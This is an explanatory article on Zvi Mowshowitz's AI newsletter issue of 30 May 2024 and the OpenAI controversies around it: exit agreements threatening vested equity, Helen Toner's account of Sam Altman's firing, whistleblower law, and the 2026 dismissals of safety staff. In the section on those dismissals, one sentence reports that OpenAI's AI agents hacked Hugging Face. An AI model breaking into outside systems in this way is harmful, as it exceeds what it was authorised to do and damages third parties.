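# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #66: Oh to Be Less Online" and the AI safety news of late May 2024

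## The weekly post, the state of OpenAI in May 2024 and the LessOnline gathering

"AI #66: Oh to Be Less Online" is the 30 May 2024 issue of a weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He publishes it on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and copies it to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk. May 2024 was a bad month for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Two of its leading safety researchers had resigned, and the news site Vox had reported that the company threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned. A former director, Helen Toner, had also just explained on a podcast why the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier. Mowshowitz covered these stories at length in separate posts and left the weekly issue for nearly everything else. Its title alludes to LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers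 that opened in Berkeley, California, the next day.

### Mowshowitz and the weekly post

Mowshowitz told McKenzie in *Bet on it* that he spent roughly ten years playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering for a living. He then bet on sports, founded a personalised-medicine company called MetaMed that never found a market, and traded at the firm Jane Street Capital. Since about 2007 he has worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the danger that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

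Mowshowitz's weekly format dates from the pandemic. He began posting about Covid in February 2020, and the posts became weekly. Hundreds of readers told him they relied on them so they didn't have to follow the subject themselves. When he thought he had written the last one, he joked that weekly AI posts should replace them, and readers took this as a serious offer. He now describes himself as something like a "rogue journalist about AI".

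The headings stay much the same from week to week. The first, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", covers practical uses of chatbots. Later sections cover jobs, deepfakes, regulation and the week's podcasts. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and its counterpart on people who are less worried come near the end, followed by a page of jokes. Mowshowitz adds one-off headings in between to cover particular news.

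Under each heading, Mowshowitz usually quotes someone's post, adds a reply or two, and gives his own verdict. In a typical case from the previous week's issue, *AI #65*, he quotes the writer Aella, who had given ChatGPT the transcript of a teenage breakup and asked which party was more mature. He then quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher long known for warning about AI, who suspects that people will start talking in whatever way earns a chatbot's approval, or learn to slant the question so it takes their side. Mowshowitz answers "Why not both?" and doubts that shallow talk will win for long.

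Mowshowitz covers subjects too large for the weekly post in separate posts, which he links at the top of the contents list. Issue 65 has four such links, including one to his account of the departures from OpenAI.

The weekly format has lasted, though the volume of material has strained it. In *AI #121 Part 1*, from 2025, Mowshowitz split an issue in two because it had reached his "soft limit", and again promised to be more selective. *AI #155*, from 2026, still opens with mundane utility. By August 2026 he was writing five or more long posts a week. *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast from that month and his eleventh appearance on the show, introduced him as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". He told the host that he now has an AI model check his finished posts for typos, factual errors and weak spots. He still writes them himself, because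 writing is how he thinks.

### What is in issue 66

The issue opens with a backlog. After what he called the busiest two weeks so far, Mowshowitz had listed seven subjects in issue 65 that he could not get to:

- a report on AI policy from a group of US senators led by Chuck Schumer
- a claim by the economist Tyler Cowen that May 2024 was the month the AI safety movement died
- an AI summit in Seoul
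- a paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude
- Google DeepMind's new policy on scaling up its models safely
- OpenAI's "model spec", its published rules for how its models should behave
- the continuing trouble around Altman and OpenAI

A week later he had finished three of them, on OpenAI, the Schumer report and the Anthropic paper. He had also written a full reply to Cowen, then shelved it and put a few paragraphs in the weekly issue instead. The DeepMind post was due the following day. He still had to cover the Seoul summit and the model spec, as well as OpenAI again because of Toner's interview.

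Twenty-six headed sections follow, on topics such as Google's search engine recommending glue on pizza, a new safety committee at OpenAI, a paper on whether a California AI bill violates free speech, and whether AI will take more jobs than it creates. The entries range from a single line to short essays, such as the one on whether existing liability law could restrain AI developers.

The issue barely covers the two OpenAI stories that dominated the week. Mowshowitz never sets out the terms of the exit agreements, the releases that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. He alludes to them in a few asides, such as a remark about "how scummy OpenAI has been acting" that introduces a complaint about Meta. He mentions Toner's interview in the introduction and again in the section on podcasts, where he promises to cover it properly elsewhere.

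He did so in two companion posts. *OpenAI: Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), published on 28 May, goes through the exit agreements and the documents behind them. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (Mowshowitz, 2024), published on the same day as issue 66, gives notes on the podcast and discusses its implications. An earlier post, *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024), published on 20 May, covers the resignations and the first news of the agreements. Issue 66 alone shows that something was badly wrong at OpenAI but explains very little about what it was.

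### How reliable it is

Mowshowitz does not try to be neutral. In issue 66 he calls the US Federal Trade Commission "continuously unhinged", says that economists' projections of AI's effects make no sense, and defends the California bill against its critics line by line. He also has a financial interest in some of what he covers. He mentions buying AI stocks and reports with satisfaction that he has bet against a forecast of weak demand for AI chips.

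Mowshowitz is also open about the gaps in his reading. He is sceptical of a paper on using language models to pick investments and adds that he has not read it. He praises a three-person podcast on AI risk after one hour of it. He says he lacks the context to know how worried to be about Anthropic's board. These admissions help readers decide which verdicts to discount, but they also mean that some verdicts in the weekly post rest on a headline and a quotation.

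One item falsely reported that the toy company Hasbro had told the makers of a My Little Pony series to use AI voices for its second season, and that the producer, Cort Lane, had shut the series down in protest. The story came from someone impersonating a Hasbro employee. After publication, Mowshowitz added a note above the item saying it was untrue and left his original wording in place. He was more careful elsewhere in the issue, where he pointed out that some of the worst search answers circulating as screenshots had turned out to be fakes. The weekly post is most reliable as a dated record of what people were discussing and what one well-informed observer made of it, and its factual claims should be checked against a second source.

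Kelsey Piper's reporting in Vox is a second source on the exit agreements. In *OpenAI: Fallout*, Mowshowitz says that the OpenAI documents he discusses come from her reporting unless he notes otherwise, and that he converted her screenshots into text. He therefore relies on Piper for the core facts and adds his own commentary.

Mowshowitz had been hostile to Altman before that post, though more mildly. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that about two months earlier he had written that he liked Altman and believed Altman was trying to do what he thought was good. Someone replied with the lines that followed, which included the warning that "you cannot trust what this man tells you". The commenter still wanted to know how Mowshowitz had come to think so well of Altman in the first place, which is a fair question because his readers rely on his judgement of people.

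### OpenAI up to the end of May 2024

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise the money that large AI models require, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of both. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, who answer to shareholders, OpenAI's directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most kinds of work) benefits humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

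In early November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors.

This gave the board complete control on paper, but the staff had an effective veto: when the directors fired Altman, most employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* connects the revolt with the employees' equity, because under Altman the company had come to resemble a normal Silicon Valley startup whose commercial prospects seemed likely to make those stakes worth millions of dollars. That equity became an issue again in May 2024, when the public learned what OpenAI had been asking of people who left.

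The main events run as follows.

- 17 November 2023: The board fires Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid" with it.
- 22 November 2023: After five days Altman returns as chief executive. Toner and McCauley leave the board, and Sutskever loses his seat. D'Angelo stays, with two new directors.
- March 2024: Altman rejoins the board.
- 14 May 2024: Sutskever announces that he is leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike resigns within hours. The two led Superalignment, the company's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people.
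- 17 May 2024: Piper reports in Vox that departing staff must promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their vested equity, the stake they have already earned. The programmer Willison (2024) quotes the key passage on his blog the same day.
- 28 May 2024: Toner gives her account of the firing on The TED AI Show, a podcast. Mowshowitz publishes "OpenAI: Fallout".
- 30 May 2024: Mowshowitz publishes issue 66 and "OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks".
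- 31 May to 2 June 2024: LessOnline takes place in Berkeley.

Sutskever was one of the four directors who removed Altman, and he resigned from OpenAI almost exactly six months later. By the time of issue 66, Leike had already joined Anthropic, where Mowshowitz noted he would continue the same kind of research.

### LessOnline and the title

Mowshowitz wrote in the introduction to issue 66 that he would fly to San Francisco the next day and spend Friday through Monday at LessOnline. He invited anyone there to say hello, and suggested Monday to people in the area who wanted to meet him separately.

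Ben Pace had announced the event on LessWrong on 26 March, in *LessOnline (May 31—June 2, Berkeley, CA)* (Pace, 2024). He works at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus where the gathering took place. He described the event as "a rationalist conference". Rationalists here are the loose community around LessWrong and related blogs, who try to reason more accurately and who became concerned early about the dangers of advanced AI. The event was for the writers of such blogs and their readers, many of whom knew one another only by username. Besides Mowshowitz, Pace listed Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Agnes Callard and McKenzie among those attending. A ticket cost $400, less one cent for every point of karma, the score that LessWrong members earn from votes on what they write.

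The organisers of Manifest, a forecasting festival held at the same venue a week later, called LessOnline an "unconference", a meeting where attendees run much of the programme. On LessOnline's site, Pace and the Lightcone team invite ticket holders to add debates, workshops, readings and music to a shared schedule. LessOnline ended on the Sunday. Mowshowitz offered to meet people on the Monday, the first day of "Summer Camp", a looser week of shared work and evening talks between LessOnline and Manifest.

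The event's name is a play on LessWrong. Its subtitle is "A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet", with a footnote, "But Striving to be Less So". Mowshowitz's title turns the name back into an ordinary phrase about spending less time on the internet, which is a natural wish for him because he reads it all day and is behind on his reading. He does not explain the pun, but the obvious reference is his trip to Berkeley. The title of issue 65, "I Spy With My AI", is also the heading of one of its sections, but no section of issue 66 shares its title.

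In *LessOnline 2025* (2025), the organisers reported that they had invited more than 100 writers to the first year's gathering free of charge and sold over 300 tickets. Most of the invited writers came, including Mowshowitz. Half of those attending travelled from outside California. In the organisers' own survey, the average rating was 8.7 out of 10, and three quarters said they would come again. A firmer sign of interest is that 50 people bought tickets for the next year before its website was up. Most complaints were about crowding and difficulty finding people to talk to one to one.

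LessOnline has since become an annual event. The second ran from 30 May to 1 June 2025. The organisers scheduled the third for 5 to 7 June 2026, again at Lighthaven. *LessOnline ticket sales are live* listed early tickets at $550.

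## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI's documents call its employees' equity "Units", each a claim on the company's future profits. When someone leaves, the unvested Units go back to the company, which is normal practice, and the employee ordinarily keeps the vested ones. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose their vested Units too.

### How the agreements worked

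Kelsey Piper pieced the arrangement together from former employees and leaked documents, and published her findings in Vox on 17 and 22 May 2024. It worked in stages:

1. A new employee signed joining papers that included a line about departure. Anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel their vested Units. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader would have expected to give up little more than the right to sue.
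2. On leaving, the employee received a much longer contract under the same name. It contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise OpenAI, which lasted for life. It also restricted recruiting OpenAI's staff and interfering with its business.
3. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covered the contract itself, so a leaver who admitted to having signed it was already in breach.
4. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days instead of 60.
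5. OpenAI kept control over sales. Its equity doesn't trade on a stock exchange, so in practice holders can turn it into cash only through a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. OpenAI could leave people out.
6. OpenAI also claimed a right to buy Units back at "fair market value". Mowshowitz pointed out in "OpenAI: Fallout" that the company's official figure for that value was zero.

The third step hid the rest, so current staff had no warning of what they would have to sign, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content with OpenAI or bound to silence. After the story broke, commenters on LessWrong suggested that people keep a dated notice on their websites saying they were under no secret agreement, and take it down if they ever signed one. Internet companies have used the same device, called a warrant canary, to hint at secret government subpoenas.

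Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, faced this choice in April 2024. He was leaving because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He estimated that his equity was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later valued it at roughly $1.7 million. If he signed, he would keep the Units but could never explain in public why he had left, and OpenAI could cancel them for breach if he did. If he refused, he could criticise the company freely but expected to lose them all.

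Even a doubtful threat matters when the sums are this large. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1.7 million is an expected loss of $170,000, and most of the benefit of speaking out goes to other people. Kokotajlo refused to sign, but one LessWrong commenter made this point in defence of those who had signed, asking who would really pay millions for the right to post more criticism on Twitter.

Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which was an overstatement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post listing former staff who might still be bound, later removed three names because those people reported that they had never signed. Another former employee said in the comments that they had left before any of their equity vested, so OpenAI had nothing to threaten them with. Kokotajlo was unusual in that he had a lot to lose and talked about it publicly.

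### Who signed the documents

In her first article, as quoted by Willison, Piper described the equity at stake for a typical departing employee as "likely worth millions of dollars". Altman replied on X the next day, 18 May. He conceded, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it and never would, and that the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

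Piper's second article tested that claim against hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and Vox reproduced the most important ones.

| Document | Signatory | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Near-arbitrary power to take back former employees' equity or stop them selling it |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Leavers keep vested Units only if they sign a release within 60 days |
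| Exit agreement, in use as late as 29 April 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong non-disparagement, and an NDA covering the agreement itself |

Piper also obtained emails between OpenAI and departing employees. When one asked for more time to read the contract, a representative said the company needed a signature within seven days. Mowshowitz read another exchange as an attempt to talk an employee out of consulting a lawyer, though he noted that OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone held out. After one former employee held out and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned him that he might be unable to sell it.

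Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". His signature shows only that he approved papers containing the power to take back equity, and chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Mowshowitz argued that lawyers would not put a clause this unusual into a company's founding papers without consulting its leaders. He also quoted the argument that Altman could not have believed that former staff were all giving up, in return for nothing, their right to criticise OpenAI. This argument is good if Altman knew they were signing such promises, but that is part of the dispute.

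Mowshowitz gave little weight to the argument from Altman's defenders that he was too strategic to have set up a scheme that was bound to come out. The scheme had stayed secret for years. The case against Kwon and Lightcap is stronger than the one against Altman because their signatures were on the papers that departing employees received. Altman may have been careless, but it is very hard to believe that OpenAI's leadership as a whole was unaware of the scheme.

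OpenAI's dates don't help its case either. The company said that it had noticed the problem in February 2024 and begun updating its documents in April, but Kwon told staff in May that the team had caught it "~month ago". An agreement dated 29 April and signed by Lightcap shows that OpenAI was still using the old terms at least two months after it said it had noticed the problem. Redrafting a standard contract can take that long, but OpenAI could have emailed departing employees in the meantime to tell them to ignore the clause.

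### OpenAI's retreat and the objections to it

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing "a majority" of them from their promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also told them that it had not cancelled any vested Units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and that it would stop enforcing the clause against recruiting its staff. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, OpenAI said it would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

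In "OpenAI: Fallout", published five days later, Mowshowitz called this a large positive step but thought it insufficient. His first objection was that the new promise might not be legally binding, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and former staff had given nothing in return. OpenAI had also said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old terms, so it could change its mind. Courts do sometimes hold a company to a promise that people have relied on, but a former employee would have to go to court to find out whether this promise was enforceable.

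He also objected to the exception for mutual agreements. Senior employees with lawyers were the most likely to have negotiated one when they left, and they may also have known the most. He guessed that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, might have one.

His most practical complaint was about tender offers, which he called OpenAI's "ace in the hole". The letter of 23 May left the company free to decide who could sell. A former employee who criticised OpenAI might therefore keep the Units and never be able to sell them. Mowshowitz advised anyone in that position to sell at the first opportunity.

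OpenAI responded to these criticisms by repeating that it had never taken back vested equity. This may well be true, but OpenAI would have had no need to do so if the threat alone made nearly everyone comply.

A lawyer who drafts employment agreements contacted Mowshowitz to argue that most of what OpenAI had done was standard. The lawyer thought that people who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and that Anthropic probably used them too. But the lawyer considered the seven-day deadline seriously wrong, since 21 days is more usual, and did not accept that a "release of claims" could fairly include a lifelong ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". The two lawyers were mostly judging different clauses. Many companies ask leavers not to criticise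 them, but far fewer threaten to take back pay already earned.

The guess about Anthropic was partly right. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

OpenAI's old agreements may never have been enforceable. One lawyer, who had read only press reports, argued that a contract cannot impose unexpected new terms on someone and offer in return only what that person already owns. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who offered to represent former staff, noted that US federal law forbids employers to silence workers about their working conditions, but doesn't protect criticism on other subjects. Neither argument would have done much to reassure someone who had a week to decide whether to sign and most of their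 savings at risk.

Later evidence suggests that OpenAI released many former employees from the terms, though the number was uncertain at first. One LessWrong commenter suspected that it had written only to selected people and left out prominent safety researchers, who would then still be unable to complain. But Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, was among those who confirmed their release, and Piper later said she was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely. In August 2024 Altman went further than the letter of 23 May, saying that the company had "voided" both the non-disparagement terms and the provisions for cancelling equity.

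On 29 May, Vox Media, which owns Piper's employer, Vox, announced a deal that let OpenAI use its journalism. VentureBeat noted that the deal came soon after Vox's own reporting on OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote in issue 66 that Piper would be the test of the deal, presumably meaning that readers should watch whether she could keep reporting on OpenAI as before.

### The fight over tender offers

Former staff shared Mowshowitz's worry about sales. In late May one of them emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from a tender offer or force them to sell their Units at "fair market value", and under what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC reported this on 11 June 2024. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

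Two weeks later the company changed the policy. According to an internal document that CNBC described on 24 June, former employees, including those who had gone to work for competitors, would take part in tender offers on the same terms as current ones. OpenAI kept one preference for current staff. If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, it would reduce former employees' sales first.

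This dealt with most of the objection, and OpenAI kept to it in at least one large sale. Fortune (2024) reported in December that former staff could join a tender offer to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share, under looser rules than in earlier rounds. OpenAI still decided when sales took place, as private companies generally do. Its commitment not to exclude particular critics was only company policy, which it could in principle rewrite.

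### The "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Platformer quoted Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, accusing OpenAI's staff of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence.

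The letter's first demand, a direct response to the exit agreements, was that companies neither forbid criticism over risks nor punish it by withholding vested equity. The other three were an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body; a culture that tolerates open criticism; and protection for employees who go public after other channels have failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were not against any law. Mowshowitz discussed the letter and the continuing fallout from the exit terms in *OpenAI #8* later that month.

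In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that US law offers whistleblowers. This charge was more serious than the one in Vox because federal rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the commission. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

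Lawmakers then took up some of the letter's proposals. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which bars developers of the most advanced models from using a contract or policy to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with power to act on them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would bar retaliation against people who report AI dangers to the government or inside their company, and no employment contract could waive that protection.

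Neither measure gives staff a general right to warn the public. The California act would let someone in Kokotajlo's 2024 position take a qualifying concern to the attorney general, but it would not cover an interview with a newspaper.

### The dismissals of October 2026

That gap mattered when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

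OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company alleged a pattern of violations without giving specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, however, said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, she had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

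In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with other organisations. They wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI stood by its decision the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted the company's claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The evidence is still private, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct or made an example of people who worked closely with its critics.

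The case shows how the position of OpenAI's staff has changed since 2024. Within about a week of losing their jobs, three people published a four-page criticism of the company. Under the terms that Piper uncovered, publishing it would have put their vested Units at risk, but their letter mentions neither equity nor an exit agreement. They feared that current employees could lose their jobs without knowing which rule they had broken. Some of those employees had also spoken up, and the letter mentions a petition on the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees had signed.

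Existing law offers little help to staff who share information with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI explained that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government or raise a matter inside the company, but not when they go to private organisations or the press. Bullock thought that it probably shouldn't protect those disclosures. There is a reasonable case for that view, since a company has secrets to protect, including details that could help someone attack its systems. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Staff who work with those evaluators have to share sensitive material with them, and Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how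 staff may do this.

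## Helen Toner's account of why the board fired Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Six months later, Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, gave a much fuller explanation in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the host, Bilawal Sidhu, that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright.

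Toner said Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any one incident, but after years of such incidents the four directors could no longer believe what he told them. The board got most of its information about the company from Altman, so directors who distrusted him could not hold OpenAI to its mission.

In May 2024 outsiders had little evidence beyond Toner's word and anonymous press reports. Far more came out through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath in 2025. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reported that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026. The case went to trial in Oakland that spring. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and according to KTVU's *Live updates* the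 judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman, but the testimony bears on nearly everything Toner said.

### The ChatGPT launch

Toner said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman appears to accept this. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim assessment on LessWrong, quotes his reply. He called the launch a low-key research release, and said that the underlying model had already been available for about eight months and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans in general. Few people at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. The Atlantic reported that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

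The LessWrong assessment accepted Toner's claim but doubted that it showed misconduct, because nobody had produced a rule or request from the board that Altman had broken. Mowshowitz took a similar view in "OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks", calling it a serious failure of process that mattered little on its own. He also asked for clarification of Toner's wording, and reported that Altman had withheld information about the launch and the Startup Fund but had not lied about either. Listeners could easily miss this distinction, because Toner gave both examples right after accusing Altman of outright lying.

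Toner repeated the claim under oath. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes her as saying that the news had not surprised her because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). But she left the board months before the firing, so her testimony suggests that the directors objected well before they fell out with Altman.

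### The Startup Fund

Altman was the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that backs young AI companies. Toner said he never told the board this, while constantly claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In February 2024 the company said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to get started, and that the arrangement was temporary and gave him no financial interest. By April he no longer owned the fund.

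Altman added a tax explanation at the trial. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he testified that he had temporarily acted as the fund's general partner, the party that controls it, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity. He said giving the role to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said he had never received any money from the fund.

The LessWrong evaluation found no public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI. He had told a Senate hearing "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was true but narrower than denying any financial interest. Toner may have been referring to what he told the directors in private. Mowshowitz thought the matter could be serious, because a financial interest would mean that Altman was not an independent director and that OpenAI had wrongly described its board as mostly independent. Altman's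 explanations answer the suspicion that he profited from the fund but don't explain why he kept it from the board, which was Toner's complaint.

### Safety processes

Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes on several occasions, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. Given OpenAI's mission, this may be her most serious claim, but it is also her vaguest, because she gave no dates or examples.

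The closest sworn evidence comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Sutskever made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo in a 2023 memo to the directors, but in his deposition of 1 October 2025 he said he had heard it from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The allegation therefore depends on Murati alone, and she described a false statement made to her, not to the board. Her testimony makes Toner's claim more believable but doesn't confirm it.

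The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer used the same episode at the trial. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on the lawyer's version of events and had no firsthand knowledge of what Altman did.

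### Toner's research paper

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper for policymakers that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman was unhappy with the paper. Toner said he then started lying to other directors to push her off the board. She thought the press had exaggerated the paper's importance, since the directors were already seriously discussing firing him.

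The New York Times had earlier published a more specific version, in which Altman told other directors that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley told them this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported more mildly that Altman had "left a misleading perception" of another director's view. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, who could have been Toner and McCauley. Some directors had compared notes on their conversations with Altman, but nobody has published those notes. Altman said on 29 May 2024 that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection.

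The LessWrong evaluation reached no firm conclusion on this evidence, but leaned slightly towards Altman. Mowshowitz treated the lie as established and as the worst thing Altman had done, though Toner's interview gave the story a named source but no new proof. He thought a board must fire a chief executive who lies to it in order to change its membership. That principle is sound, because such a chief executive is undermining the only people who can dismiss him.

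Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He also said he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at least once. If Altman told a colleague that another director wanted Toner to go, this could have been true of Sutskever, though that would not excuse a false statement about McCauley.

### The executives who complained

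Toner said the decisive conversations took place in October 2023, when two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman. They described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots to support their accounts. She said they thought he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence and saw no point in giving him feedback. According to her, they had since tried to play down what they told the board.

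Press reports identified the two as Sutskever and Murati, and both had issued denials before Toner's interview. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had approached the board. Murati said she had only answered directors who asked for her opinion, had told them nothing Altman had not already heard, and had not supported the firing.

Sutskever's sworn testimony largely supports Toner's account. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, most likely at the request of one of them, Adam D'Angelo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever testified that he had thought dismissal was the right response. According to Reuters, he also testified that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*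 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns. His lawyer's denial is very hard to reconcile with this evidence.

The deposition also showed that parts of the memo were weakly supported. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. When a lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

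One of the unchecked claims was that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. On the podcast, Toner went further and said it had fired him. Paul Graham replied that he and Jessica Livingston, both co-founders of Y Combinator, had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI's new for-profit arm, and would have been happy with either choice. Mowshowitz thought precision mattered and preferred "forced to choose" or perhaps "effectively fired", but admitted that this was a double standard. Toner also repeated a Wall Street Journal report that senior staff at Loopt, Altman's first startup, had twice asked its board to fire him. That report relied on anonymous sources, and Loopt's board had kept him.

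Murati's evidence supports only part of Toner's account. In her deposition she said Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, and that problems continued after his return. But Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes her calling her concerns "completely management related". Field also describes a list of complaints from September 2022 that Murati had apparently given to Altman directly, which fits her statement that he had heard her concerns before. She testified that she wanted him back in November 2023 because OpenAI was in danger of falling apart and the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

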